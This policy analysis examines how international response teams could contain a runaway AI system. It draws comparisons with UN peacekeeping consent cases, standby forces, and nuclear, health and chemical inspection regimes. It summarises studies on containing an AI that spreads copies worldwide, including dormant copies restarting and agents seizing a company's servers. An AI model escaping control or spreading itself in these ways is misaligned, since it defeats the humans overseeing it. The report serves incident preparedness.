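Evaluators also depend on the operator's goodwill. Under the agencies' practices, evaluators only assess the risk, and the operator's senior leadership decides whether it is low enough to start or resume a run. An operator that wanted to resist could cancel the evaluators' passes when the incident began, or hold them to a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to talk to the team. A law or licence could prevent both, but it would have to be in place before the evaluators were needed, and it would have to cover the operator involved. Evaluators at a few famous companies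 couldn't help if the operator were an unknown tenant in a rented data centre.

The objection that outsiders don't know the operator's system is right about repairing it, but much weaker when the aim is only to stop it. A cloud provider's engineers know their own network, and they can disconnect a customer's machines without knowing anything about the model. An outside team avoids most of the danger if it leaves the disconnecting to them and touches nothing itself. Embedded evaluators would then help most by telling the engineers which machines to disconnect.

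### When copies are running elsewhere

The cases so far involve a system with one operator. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on machines the company owns or rents, and users send their requests there, so the company can stop the model everywhere with one decision. If it refuses, its suppliers can also stop the model, though more clumsily.

Once the weights are on other people's machines, each site has its own operator, suppliers and host state. If 40 organisations in 12 countries hold a copy, the developer's consent covers none of them, though the developer can still help by describing the file and how the model tends to behave. Weights can spread through open release as well as through escape or theft. If agents built on a freely downloadable model such as GLM-5.2 misbehaved, its developer could not recall it.

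*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI adequately. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) plans for the extreme case, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It separates containing a system from eliminating it. Responders contain the system by cutting off the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it needs to operate. If they reconnect everything before they have eliminated the system, a dormant copy can start up, and they will have to contain it again.

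Gruetzemacher's measures fall into three classes of severity. The mildest class includes monitoring more closely and isolating particular systems. The second includes shutting down networks and denying access to computing facilities, with an internationally coordinated response. In the most severe class, responders shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Gruetzemacher warns that losing power could directly affect people who depend on life-support equipment.

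For accidents, such as when many AI systems interact too fast for people to oversee them, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can reset quickly, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. A circuit-breaker would need no team or consent on the day, only an operator or regulator willing to install it beforehand. That makes it the most practical part of the framework, since the rest deals with events that have never happened. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics aside, but he notes that dealing with a system entrenched in many countries will require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty.

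*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND study, examines three ways the United States might try to act on the whole world at once without asking everybody. It considers only a rogue AI that threatens catastrophe and is spreading worldwide, or is likely to.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer's rough estimate is that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. The walls of data centres might still protect the machines inside, while the power grids that people need could fail. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might retaliate.

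Shutting down the internet would mean manipulating the systems that direct traffic and look up domain names, or physically disconnecting key equipment. This could slow the AI's spread and hinder coordination between its copies. But the internet has so many alternative routes that some traffic would probably continue, and people would lose services they depend on. Vermeer's remaining option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He considers this more targeted but speculative, and whoever released the programs might lose control of them too.

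Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world, and that countries should coordinate and plan before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his conclusion does not cover a system in one known place. For a system in many places, planning would have to include agreements with cloud providers in many countries to search for a particular file and disconnect the machines that hold it. If even one provider refused, a copy could keep running.

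## Whose consent has United Nations peacekeeping needed?

United Nations peacekeepers have needed a government's consent to enter its territory, except where no government existed. International law did not require permission from the rebels, militias and local commanders they met there, but some missions failed because those people would not cooperate. An AI operator is more like a local commander than a government. Its refusal does not make an outside team's presence unlawful under international law, but it can still prevent the team from succeeding.

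### The three principles

The UN Charter does not mention peacekeeping. The practice began in 1948 with military observers in the Middle East, and the United Nations set out its rules in a 2008 handbook, *Principles and Guidelines*, usually called the Capstone Doctrine. Under these rules, peacekeepers deploy with the consent of the main parties to the conflict, carry out their mandate impartially, and use force only in self-defence or in defence of the mandate.

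The handbook's case for consent is mostly practical. Consent lets a mission move freely and deal politically with everyone, and a mission without it may become a party to the war. The handbook distinguishes impartiality from neutrality by comparing peacekeepers to a good referee, who favours neither side but still penalises fouls. "Defence of the mandate" covers resistance to anyone who uses force to try to stop peacekeepers from doing their job. UN instructors still teach the same three principles (United Nations, *Principles of UN Peacekeeping*, 2026).

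Peace enforcement, which the Security Council authorises under Chapter VII, may in practice look much like "robust" peacekeeping, in which the Council lets peacekeepers fight militias and protect civilians. The handbook distinguishes the two by level of force and by consent. Robust peacekeepers use force locally, with the consent of "the host nation and/or the main parties to the conflict". Enforcement does not need that consent and can extend to war against a state.

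The phrase "and/or" leaves open what happens when the government agrees and an important armed group does not. Here, strategic consent means the government's agreement, and local consent means that of armed groups and commanders on the spot. The handbook says a mission may have the main parties' agreement and still meet local resistance, especially where leaders have poor control over their own forces. Peacekeepers then need the skills and equipment to cope, and may use force as a last resort. But if a main party withdraws its consent completely, the handbook says the reason for having the mission is in doubt.

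A party can also withdraw consent without announcing it, by leaving the agreement in place but restricting where the peacekeepers may go. The handbook treats this as a de facto withdrawal.

### Egypt admits a force and then sends it away

In 1956 Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France could veto any action by the Security Council, so the General Assembly created the UN Emergency Force (UNEF) to supervise a ceasefire. The Assembly could not impose soldiers on any country, and its resolution called for a force "with the consent of the nations concerned".

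Egypt bargained before it let the soldiers in. The first troops waited for several days at an airbase in Naples while it sought an assurance that it could have them removed. Egypt also turned down a Canadian infantry battalion, the Queen's Own Rifles, because it considered the name and uniform too British, and Canada sent support units instead.

President Nasser and the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, settled on a vague formula. Egypt declared that, in exercising its sovereign rights over the force, it would be guided "in good faith" by its acceptance of the Assembly's resolution. The UN declared that it was willing to keep the force in Egypt until its task was complete. Neither declaration specified who would decide when the task was complete. The Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957) reproduces a memorandum on these talks, according to which Egypt had the right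 from the start to decide on the force's presence, and the only question was whether that right "should and could in some way be limited".

The United Nations Emergency Force was meant to be stationed on both sides of the line between Egypt and Israel, but Israel refused to have it. It operated only on the Egyptian side for more than ten years, until Egypt withdrew its consent, which was enough to end the mission.

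In May 1967, Egypt withdrew its consent to the United Nations force on its territory. The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967) records that at 10 p.m. on 16 May an Egyptian brigadier handed the force's commander, Major-General Rikhye, a letter asking him to pull back his observation posts, and told him to leave two of them that night. Rikhye answered that he took orders only from the Secretary-General, U Thant. The next day Egyptian soldiers occupied one of the posts. On 18 May they forced UN sentries out of others, and the sentries did not fight because they had no mandate to. The formal demand for the whole force to leave reached U Thant in New York at noon that day, and he had agreed to it by about 7 p.m.

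U Thant gave separate legal and practical reasons. His legal reason was that the force had entered under an agreement with Egypt and could stay only while Egypt consented. He added that no official UN document limited Egypt's freedom to withdraw its consent.

U Thant's practical reasons for withdrawing UNEF would have applied even if he had had the legal right to keep it in place. UNEF worked as a buffer because Egyptian troops had agreed to keep out of a strip along the line. Once they moved up to the line, as they were entitled to do on their own territory, the buffer was gone. U Thant doubted that he could even have kept the force supplied. Two of the governments that had lent troops quickly told him they would withdraw them, and he expected others to follow. He had already told the Security Council, in the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967), that peacekeeping depends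 on the "co-operation and goodwill" of the local authorities as well as on their consent.

Israel objected that Egypt should not be able to end the arrangement alone. Some countries with troops in the force thought the decision belonged to the General Assembly or the Security Council. When U Thant asked whether the force could move to the Israeli side of the line, Israel's representative called the idea entirely unacceptable.

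U Thant was defending himself against the charge that he had helped cause a war, and his legal argument is weaker than he made it sound. On 17 May he had reminded Egypt's representative in writing of the "good faith" declaration, so he presumably thought it mattered. The practical argument is much harder to answer. UNEF had 3,378 people, of whom 32 held the position at Sharm el Sheikh that controlled Israel's access to the Red Sea. A ruling that Egypt had broken its word would not have brought food to their camps. War broke out on 5 June, while most of the force was still waiting to leave, and 15 peacekeepers died.

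### The Congo and the World Court

The Congo shows how a UN mission invited by the government can act against a local party. The country became independent from Belgium on 30 June 1960. Its army mutinied, Belgian troops intervened, and the Congolese government appealed to the UN. The Security Council authorised military assistance on 14 July, and about 3,500 soldiers had arrived by 18 July.

The leaders of Katanga, a rich mining province that had just declared independence, did not want UN troops, but the UN sent them in August 1960. In September the president and the prime minister each claimed to have dismissed the other, so for a time it was also unclear who could give strategic consent on the Congo's behalf. In 1961 the Security Council authorised force, first to prevent civil war and later to remove foreign mercenaries. UN troops fought Katanga's forces several times and ended the secession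 in January 1963.

Some states, including France and the Soviet Union, refused to pay for these operations. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs of UNEF and the Congo mission counted as expenses of the organisation, which the Assembly can divide among all members. The Court answered yes, by nine votes to five, in its opinion *Certain Expenses* (1962).

Under the Charter, only the Security Council can order coercive action, so the Court first had to address the objection that the General Assembly lacked the power to create UNEF. It replied that the Assembly may organise peacekeeping "at the request, or with the consent, of the States concerned", because this is not coercion. UNEF's task was to "secure" a ceasefire, a word that could have suggested enforcement, but the resolution required the consent of the nations concerned. The Assembly also approved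 the Secretary-General's plan, under which the force would enter Egypt with the government's consent.

The Congo mission was a harder case because its soldiers had been in combat. The Court held that it was not enforcement either, because the UN had not authorised its troops to take military action against any state. Katanga claimed to be a state, but no government had recognised it. The Court's test concerned only force against states, so the consent of a rebel province was not required.

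*Certain Expenses* is a weak basis for a general law of intervention, because it is an advisory opinion about a budget and the Court declined to name the Charter article on which the Congo mission rested. But the Court also addressed measures far milder than sending soldiers. It said that the General Assembly may set up bodies to investigate, observe or supervise, and that how they operate depends on the consent of the states concerned. An AI inspection team that the Assembly created would therefore need the host state's permission even to observe.

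### Bosnia and Somalia without local consent

Bosnia's government accepted the UN force during the war of 1992 to 1995. The Bosnian Serb army, which held most of the country, tolerated the force when that was convenient and decided which convoys could pass. In 1993 the Security Council declared six towns "safe areas" and approved about 7,600 extra troops to protect them, though the Secretary-General had advised that deterring attacks would take about 34,000. By July 1995 the Dutch battalion in one of the towns, Srebrenica, was short of fuel and ammunition because the Bosnian Serb forces besieging the town had blocked its supplies. They took the town and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

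The mission had a sound legal basis, with the government's consent and Security Council resolutions that allowed some use of force. Its trouble was practical, because it depended for its diesel on an army that wanted it to leave.

The peace agreement that ended the war handled consent differently. The parties accepted a NATO-led force of about 60,000 and agreed in writing that it could use force to make them comply. A commander who later blocked a road was breaking an agreement his own side had signed, and he faced troops with tanks. The signed agreement and the tanks probably both mattered, but the parties were also worn out by then and had just settled the main questions between them.

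Somalia had no central government after 1991. When the UN wanted to send 500 Pakistani soldiers to guard food aid in Mogadishu, it had to negotiate with the faction leaders, and General Mohamed Farah Aidid took months to agree. In December 1992 the Security Council authorised a large American-led force under Chapter VII without seeking the factions' consent. A UN mission with similar powers took over in 1993, with the job of disarming the factions.

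On 5 June 1993, Pakistani peacekeepers went to inspect weapons stores belonging to Aidid, including one at his radio station. The UN had notified his side the day before. His militia killed 24 of the peacekeepers. The mission then spent months hunting him. The United States decided to pull out after 18 American soldiers died in an American-commanded raid in October. The UN left in March 1995, while Somalia was still at war.

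Nobody in Somalia could have made that inspection unlawful by refusing consent, because the Security Council had authorised the mission. The case suggests that even a strong legal mandate might not be enough to deal with an unwilling operator. The comparison is limited, though, because a company in a dispute over server logs is very unlikely to respond with gunfire.

### A brigade with the government's blessing

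In March 2013 the Security Council added a Force Intervention Brigade of about 3,000 soldiers from Malawi, South Africa and Tanzania to the existing mission in the eastern Congo. It did so with clear strategic consent, but without regard to whether the armed groups consented. The brigade was to "neutralize" those groups, alone or alongside the Congolese army. The Council called the brigade exceptional and denied that it set a precedent.

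The brigade succeeded at first. The rebel group M23, which had captured the city of Goma the year before, gave up in November 2013. But the brigade still needed a willing and acceptable partner. In early 2015 the Congolese government chose two generals to lead a campaign against another group. The UN suspected both generals of human rights abuses and withheld its support, so the planned joint campaign did not take place. M23 later rebuilt and took Goma again in January 2025.

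### Mali tells the UN to leave

The mission in Mali had about 13,000 soldiers and police and a Chapter VII mandate from the Security Council, which created it in 2013. Army officers seized power in Bamako in 2020 and over the next years restricted the mission's flights and movements, much as the handbook describes a withdrawal of consent in fact. In June 2023 Mali's foreign minister told the Council that the mission must leave without delay. Two weeks later the Council voted unanimously to end the mission and gave it until the end of the year to leave.

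The mandate arguably allowed the Council to insist that the mission stay, but no member proposed keeping 13,000 people in a country whose army wanted them out. The withdrawal itself was dangerous. The United Nations' training material mentions logistical constraints beyond the mission's control and a UN aircraft that came under fire while landing.

A government's consent is legally necessary unless the Council overrides it, and the Mali case suggests that a mission may need it in practice even then. The law does not require a militia's consent, but whether a mission can manage without that consent depends on how strong the militia is and what the mission needs from the militia.

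### Where an AI operator fits

The table compares the people whose cooperation peacekeepers have needed with their nearest equivalents in an AI incident. The legal column omits Chapter VII and the other exceptions in international law.

| In peacekeeping | In an AI incident | Does refusal bar the mission in international law? | What refusal does in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host government, such as Egypt or Mali | Host state | Yes | Its police keep the team out or send it home. |
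| Armed group or local commander | Operator | No; national law decides | The team lacks passwords, logs and people who know the machines. |
| Neighbouring state, such as Israel | Another state where copies are running | Only on its own territory | The copies there keep running. |
| Government that lends troops | Government or employer that lends engineers | Only for its own people | The team loses members, perhaps halfway through. |

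The operator belongs in the second row because it is not a state. If it is foreign-owned, it may be able to claim compensation from the host state afterwards under an investment treaty, but it cannot use the treaty to keep the team out on the day. In practice, the operator can still delay the team after admitting it, for example by seating it in a meeting room and taking six hours to find the right engineer, much as a roadblock delays a convoy.

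OpenAI's limits on what the METR and Redwood investigators could examine show how much an operator controls after it consents. The limits were not obstruction of this sort, since everyone knew the terms at the outset.

An operator also differs from a militia in ways that mostly favour the team. The host state's courts can seize a company's bank accounts and premises and imprison its directors, whereas Aidid could ignore a summons. An operator's refusal is therefore much less of an obstacle than a warlord's, provided that the host state is willing to act.

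A government could depend on the company for its army's software or a large share of its economy, or it could run the system itself. In these cases the operator's refusal is also the state's, and the closer precedent is Egypt in 1967.

A response team's work also differs from peacekeeping, which depends largely on other people's cooperation. UNEF's buffer zone, for example, existed because Egyptian soldiers stayed out of it. A cloud provider can disconnect a computer even if its owner objects to the team, so the team needs less local consent to stop a system than peacekeepers need for their work. It may need more consent to find out what went wrong, because even soldiers who force their way into a data centre cannot make an unwilling engineer explain the logs truthfully.

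A short task should also make strategic consent easier to get. Egypt had foreign troops on its soil for ten and a half years, which U Thant called a very long time for any country. An AI team might need to stay for only three days. A government that would never accept a standing foreign presence might accept a visit with an end date. And if the team cuts a connection within an hour, it has done its main job before anyone can withdraw consent.

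An AI incident leaves little time to obtain consent, a problem that peacekeeping never solved. UNEF's troops could wait in Naples while diplomats argued over wording. In 1967, the Security Council first met five days after U Thant reported the crisis, and it took no action. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over groups of its servers in less than 13 hours. Negotiating consent would take longer than such an incident, so the host state would have to give it beforehand.

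UNEF shows how such a promise can go wrong. The "good faith" formula let each side interpret it as it liked for a decade, and gave U Thant nothing he could use when they disagreed. A host state's advance consent to an AI team should at least specify who declares the incident over and whether the state may end the visit before then. The Bosnia agreement is a better model because the parties accepted in advance what would happen to anyone who obstructed the force. An AI team would have no armed force of its own, so the host state's police would have to deal with obstruction, as the Congolese army was meant to do for the 2013 brigade. The team would be just as exposed as the brigade if the government lost interest.

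Governments would probably also want a say over who comes, as Egypt had with UNEF. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's engineers near its companies' model weights, however impartial the team's mandate. UNEF left the Canadian infantry at home to satisfy Egypt, but this took days, which an AI team might not have. The team would therefore need a list of people whom the host state had already accepted, with enough names to cover for anyone asleep or abroad.

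## Have teams pledged in advance arrived when they were called?

Forces that governments pledged in advance have rarely arrived on time, and some were never sent. Small expert teams have done better, and nuclear and health specialists have often reached a country within days of its request. Nearly all these arrangements let the sender refuse, so the right to refuse does not explain the difference by itself. How much the sender stood to lose by agreeing and how many governments had to agree mattered more.

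### The forces in Article 43

The founders of the United Nations wanted the Security Council to have soldiers on call. *Article 43* of the UN Charter commits every member to provide forces when the Council calls for them, but only under special agreements that set their number, type and readiness. In return, governments would have received a vote in the Council on how to use their troops (Harvard Law School primer, 2024).

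In 1947 a committee of senior officers from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council sent the Council 41 draft articles. The officers disagreed on several points, including whether each of the five should contribute equal forces. No government ever signed an agreement to provide forces, and the Council deleted the subject from its list of pending matters in 1997, according to the UN's record of its practice.

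The Cold War was the main reason, but the promise was also a large commitment. A government that signed could have had its soldiers called to a war it had not chosen. Later arrangements attracted more governments because they required a smaller commitment.

### Standby pledges and Rwanda

Under the UN Standby Arrangements System, which began in 1993, governments told the UN which units, specialists or equipment they could provide and how quickly. A pledge created no automatic obligation (United Nations, *Security Council Invites Member States to Provide Information on Elements They Might*, 1995), and governments decided on each request separately.

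By the end of October 1995, 47 states had confirmed pledges totalling 55,000 people, most of them infantry. The UN had asked for individuals within seven days, units to receive the other troops within 14, and everyone else within 30. Few governments could meet those deadlines, and many needed more than 90 days.

Inter Press Service reported at one point that 62 countries were willing to take part, but only five had signed agreements. The United States and Germany announced that they would not set troops aside in advance, according to the US Congressional Research Service report *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force*.

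The system's best-known failure came early, in Rwanda. In April 1994 extremists in the country's government and army began a genocide that killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The Security Council first cut the UN mission there to 270 people, then on 17 May authorised up to 5,500 troops. According to the Congressional Research Service, 19 governments had by then agreed to keep troops on standby, but none agreed to send any to Rwanda.

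A month later the mission had 503 people, including 354 troops. The United Nations' *Letter Dated 19 June 1994 from the Secretary-General Addressed to the President* (1994) lists the offers the Secretary-General had received. His staff had approached more than 50 countries. Ethiopia offered a fully equipped infantry battalion. Ghana, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe offered battalions and four other African countries offered smaller units, all on condition that someone else supplied the equipment they lacked. The United States offered 50 armoured vehicles and Britain 50 trucks. Italy and the Netherlands each offered an aircraft, on condition that it stayed out of Rwandan airspace.

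Most of the governments willing to send soldiers had no vehicles for them, and the governments that did have vehicles were unwilling to send troops. The new peacekeepers arrived in late July, according to Human Rights Watch, and by then rebels had driven out the government responsible for the genocide.

Rwanda was an unusually hard test of the standby system, which was barely a year old. Soldiers had murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers there in April 1994, and on 3 May the UN Security Council (1994) was still welcoming the Secretary-General's intention to devise the system. A more mature system might have found the vehicles sooner. But the UN's independent inquiry (report available on ReliefWeb) found a persistent lack of political will among member states, which a better list of pledged resources would not have fixed.

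Delays also occurred where the danger was much lower. The Council added three infantry battalions to its mission on the border between Iraq and Kuwait in February 1993, and one of them was not fully in place until January 1994. Yet governments can improvise when enough of them want to go. In 1960, the UN had troops in the Congo within four days, with no standby system.

### A brigade that trained together

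Denmark, Canada and several other countries tried a closer arrangement after Rwanda. In 1996 they founded the Standby High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG), a force of several thousand with a permanent planning staff near Copenhagen. Its officers planned and trained together before a crisis, but each government still decided whether to send its troops.

The brigade's main deployment was to Ethiopia and Eritrea, which had stopped fighting a border war and accepted UN troops. According to CDISS Commentary's *Peacekeeping Operations*, the UN aimed to have the force there within 30 days. Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands agreed to take part on 15 September 2000, the day the Security Council authorised the larger force. The brigade's non-permanent staff trained together within three weeks. Its units arrived in November, according to UNMEE, the UN mission they joined, so they were at least two weeks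 late.

That was still quick for the UN, and only three governments had to agree. Koops (2011), in *Das Ende der multinationalen UN-Eingreiftruppe (SHIRBRIG)*, calls the brigade the most successful attempt so far to approach the ideal of a UN army. He advised the brigade's commander during its last months, which may have made his assessment generous, but he also blames institutional, structural and political problems for its failure.

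The members of SHIRBRIG, a multinational standby brigade for UN peacekeeping, ended its operations on 30 June 2009. In a public statement (SHIRBRIG, 2008), they mentioned other pressing commitments and said that other forums could now support the UN better. Soldiers on standby usually have another job, and their governments may need them for it.

### The UN's current list

In 2015, the UN replaced the old standby system with the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System. The United Nations' *What we do* describes four levels of readiness. At Level 1, a government has only registered a unit. At Level 2, UN staff have visited the unit and expect it to be ready within 180 days. At Level 3, its people and equipment match the UN's requirements, and the expected time falls to 120 days. Units at the Rapid Deployment Level must be ready within 60 days.

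The rules for this top level, in the United Nations' *The Rapid Deployment Level of the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System* (2023), penalize refusal. UN inspectors visit the unit and check all its major equipment. While the unit waits, the UN pays its government a quarter of the usual maintenance rate for that equipment. When the UN asks for the unit, the government has five days to accept or refuse. If it refuses, it loses the waiting payment and the UN removes the unit from the level for the rest of the budget year. The government can also end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The 60 days cover getting the unit ready at its port or airport, but not the journey.

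Governments have deployed 13 units from this level, and 14 units with almost 3,000 people are now on it. The record is better than in 1994 but hard to interpret without knowing how many governments the UN asked and how many refused. The reserve is also thin. In its *Uniformed Capability Requirements Paper June 2026* (2026), the UN warned of "important gaps" in infantry and aviation after choosing one infantry battalion for the Congo.

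### The battlegroups that stayed at home

The European Union promised battlegroups of 1,500 troops that could deploy within five to ten days (Meyer, van Osch and Reykers, *From EU Battlegroups to RDC*, 2024). The battlegroups became fully operational in 2007, but the EU has never deployed one, despite several opportunities.

EU member states must agree unanimously before a battlegroup can be used. Countries took turns on standby and paid most of the cost of their own troops, so those on duty when a crisis came would have had to pay for the deployment while the others paid little. In *EU Battlegroups*, Eurocorps (a multinational military headquarters that has led battlegroups) lists financial solidarity among the obstacles, along with political will and usability. Finabel (2024), an organisation of European armies, points out that governments that did want to act often preferred to do so alone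 or with partners outside the EU.

Their successor, the EU Rapid Deployment Capacity, combines battlegroups with other forces, up to 5,000 troops in all. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) announced in *Common Security and Defence Policy* (2025) that it was operational. Governments have agreed to share more of the costs, which removes one reason to refuse a deployment, but the decision must still be unanimous, so any of the 27 can block it. They have held four live exercises, but the EEAS factsheet *European Union Rapid Deployment Capacity* (June 2026) mentions no real deployment.

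### Experts who come on request

Expert teams start with a country that wants help, which makes their task much easier.

The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident led to the Assistance Convention, a treaty under which a state can ask other states for help with a nuclear or radiation emergency, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help, and it may say no. The requesting state directs the overall work on its territory, while the sender names someone to supervise its own people. Senders may help for free or ask for their costs back. The treaty also protects helpers from being sued or prosecuted locally for their work, although states could opt out of that part when they joined.

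About 40 states have registered specialists and equipment in the IAEA's Response and Assistance Network, whose teams can be very small. In May 2001 Panama asked for help after a hospital had given radiotherapy patients too much radiation, and the IAEA had doctors and physicists there within about a week. They arrived quickly because only a few people were needed, the site was safe, and Panama wanted them there.

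The World Health Organization (WHO) founded its Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network in 2000. It has more than 300 member institutions, including laboratories, universities and public health agencies. After an affected country asks for help or accepts an offer, the WHO asks the members for people with the right skills. The institutions usually keep paying these specialists' salaries, and the WHO covers their travel and living costs. The WHO coordinates the specialists on site, but the country's health ministry remains in charge.

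The network has sent out thousands of specialists, some within a day or two, but the affected country can still delay them. When the respiratory disease SARS spread in China in 2003, a WHO team reached Beijing on 23 February, but the WHO could not send people to Guangdong, the province where the outbreak had begun, until early April. In West Africa in 2014, the first specialists reached Guinea within about a week after Ebola was confirmed, but the network could not supply nearly enough people for what became the largest Ebola epidemic on record.

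The closest equivalents to AI incident teams are in cybersecurity. Lithuania leads a group of EU countries that run the Cyber Rapid Response Teams. Each team has roughly 8 to 12 specialists from different national agencies. A member, an EU institution or a partner country can ask for a team, and the participating states decide whether to send it and pay for their own people. A lead country manages the team, but the host controls access to its networks. Ukraine asked for help in February 2022, and the participating states activated a team on 22 February, two days before Russia invaded. Little is public about what the team went on to do, so the activation is evidence that the states made the political decision quickly, but not that the team repaired systems quickly.

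The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private security companies that the EU contracts before an incident, under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025. National authorities, EU bodies and some partner countries can request the companies' help, and national authorities and EU bodies should have an answer within 48 hours. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve with about €36 million for three years. The organisation receiving help directs the work, and if no emergency comes up, it can spend the prepaid hours on preparation, such as testing its defences. The reserve is too new to judge by its results.

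### The record compared

The last column covers only those who supply or approve the help. The host state could also refuse a peacekeeping force or an expert team, except in the cases described in the peacekeeping discussion above.

| Arrangement | Size | Promised time | Actual use | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43 forces | Never agreed | Never agreed | None | Every state, by not signing |
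| UN Standby Arrangements | 55,000 people from 47 states in 1995 | UN asked for 7 to 30 days; some states needed over 90 | None of the 19 governments with pledges sent troops to Rwanda in 1994 | Each sender, every time |
| SHIRBRIG | Several thousand | 30 days | Ethiopia and Eritrea, at least two weeks late; smaller tasks elsewhere | Each sender, every time |
| UN Rapid Deployment Level | 14 units, almost 3,000 people | 60 days to reach the port | 13 units | The sender, at the price of its waiting payment |
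| EU Battlegroups | 1,500 each | 5 to 10 days | Never | Any EU member |
| EU Rapid Deployment Capacity | Up to 5,000 | 10 days for its battlegroup | Four exercises | Any EU member |
| IAEA assistance network | Specialists from about 40 states | A prompt answer | Small teams, such as Panama's in about a week | The state that receives the request |
| WHO outbreak network | More than 300 institutions | No binding deadline | Thousands of specialists | Each institution |
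| EU Cyber Rapid Response Teams | About 8 to 12 per team | No binding deadline | Activated for Ukraine in 2022 | The participating states |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Companies under contract | An answer within 48 hours for EU users | Too new to judge | The EU, when it assesses a request |

### Why some moved and others did not

No state has ever signed an automatic commitment to send a team, so the record cannot confirm the natural conclusion that commitments should be automatic. Article 43 suggests that governments resist them. The Cybersecurity Reserve comes closest, because a company that the EU has paid is in breach of contract if it fails to turn up. This commitment is easier to enforce because it comes from a business rather than a government.

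The number of governments that must agree seems to matter a lot. Three were enough for SHIRBRIG's deployment and one can be enough for nuclear assistance, but a battlegroup needs all of them. An AI team that had to wait for a unanimous vote would probably arrive too late, even if nobody objected. Member governments would do better to authorize one official in advance to decide, within agreed limits.

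Joint training helps a team work once it has been deployed, but it does not get the team sent. SHIRBRIG's staff trained together and were deployed, while the battlegroups trained together for almost two decades without being deployed.

Money also has a limited effect. Rwanda might have received troops sooner if the UN had kept armoured vehicles in store, because several African governments were ready to send soldiers and lacked only the equipment. But no payment would have persuaded a rich country that feared casualties to send troops. The expert teams avoided much of this problem because sending them was cheap and fairly safe.

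The comparison is a little unfair to the soldiers, who faced harder tasks. The doctors invited to Panama met no resistance. An AI team helping a willing host state would be in a similar position, even if the operator objected. But if the team's work threatened a company that the host state wanted to protect, the governments lending specialists would risk a quarrel with that state, however small the team, and some might refuse, as governments did over Rwanda.

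### Who would staff an AI team?

The team could be small, like the three-person outside investigation at OpenAI. But most people with recent experience of the largest AI systems work for a few operators, including the companies whose incidents the team would have to handle.

An operator's own employees cannot act for an outside team that is overriding their employer. A competitor's employees might be the best qualified, but the operator would have good reason to fear for its trade secrets, and the competitor might gain from a long shutdown. Since the host state may also reject some people, a roster needs many more people than the team will include.

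Suppose the team needs ten people, and each person on the roster has a one-in-three chance of being available and acceptable. A roster of 30 would provide ten people on average, but often fewer. A roster of about 45 would provide at least ten in roughly 19 cases out of 20 if people became unavailable for unrelated reasons, but their reasons would be related. An attack that exploited software many AI companies use would keep all their best engineers at home at the same time, as other commitments did with SHIRBRIG's soldiers.

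The core of the team should therefore come from government AI institutes, independent evaluators, universities, cloud providers and security companies. They can preserve evidence and tell suppliers what to disconnect. Engineers from rival operators could answer technical questions remotely, without seeing the weights or the full logs.

Employers outside the AI companies could sign contracts, like those of the Cybersecurity Reserve, that pay them in advance to release named people within hours. The same payment would give little incentive to an operator with billions in revenue, which could forfeit it as easily as a government forfeits the UN's waiting payment. A legal duty to release staff would be more effective. Many countries already protect the jobs of military reservists when the army calls them up, and a legislature could protect AI specialists in a similar way. It could also bar employers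 from punishing them for what they did on the team.

Former employees of the operators would be attractive recruits, but confidentiality agreements may bind them, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. Someone who left a company two years ago may never have worked with the systems it runs now. The UN reinspects its most prepared units after two budget years, but an AI roster would probably need checks and joint exercises every few months, which would cost money even in years when nobody calls the team.

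## Which international regimes let outsiders act without an invitation?

Four international regimes have let outsiders act without an invitation at the time, but none would get a response team into a private data centre fast enough to stop a runaway AI agent. Under two of them, which cover chemical weapons and nuclear material, states agree in advance by treaty to admit inspectors, and then use their own laws to open private sites. A third lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship in trouble on the high seas, where no state has territory. The Security Council imposed the fourth on Iraq after a war. The chemical treaty fits a data centre best, because it covers private sites on a state's own land, but its inspectors can only establish facts.

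### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. Its organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, routinely inspects the sites that members declare. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection, which the suspected state has no right to refuse. The inspection can cover any place on that state's territory or under its control, including undeclared sites and private factories.

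*Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the accusing state decide whether to call for an inspection. The state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General, who checks that it is complete and sends a team. The 41-member Executive Council does not have to approve the inspection, and can stop it only within 12 hours and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

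OPCW inspectors go to an accused state unless 31 other states on the Council vote to stop them, whereas the EU's battlegroups can deploy only by unanimous agreement. But OPCW staff cannot start an inspection themselves, however alarming their information. Only member states can, as the Director-General reminded them in a speech published by the OPCW (2025).

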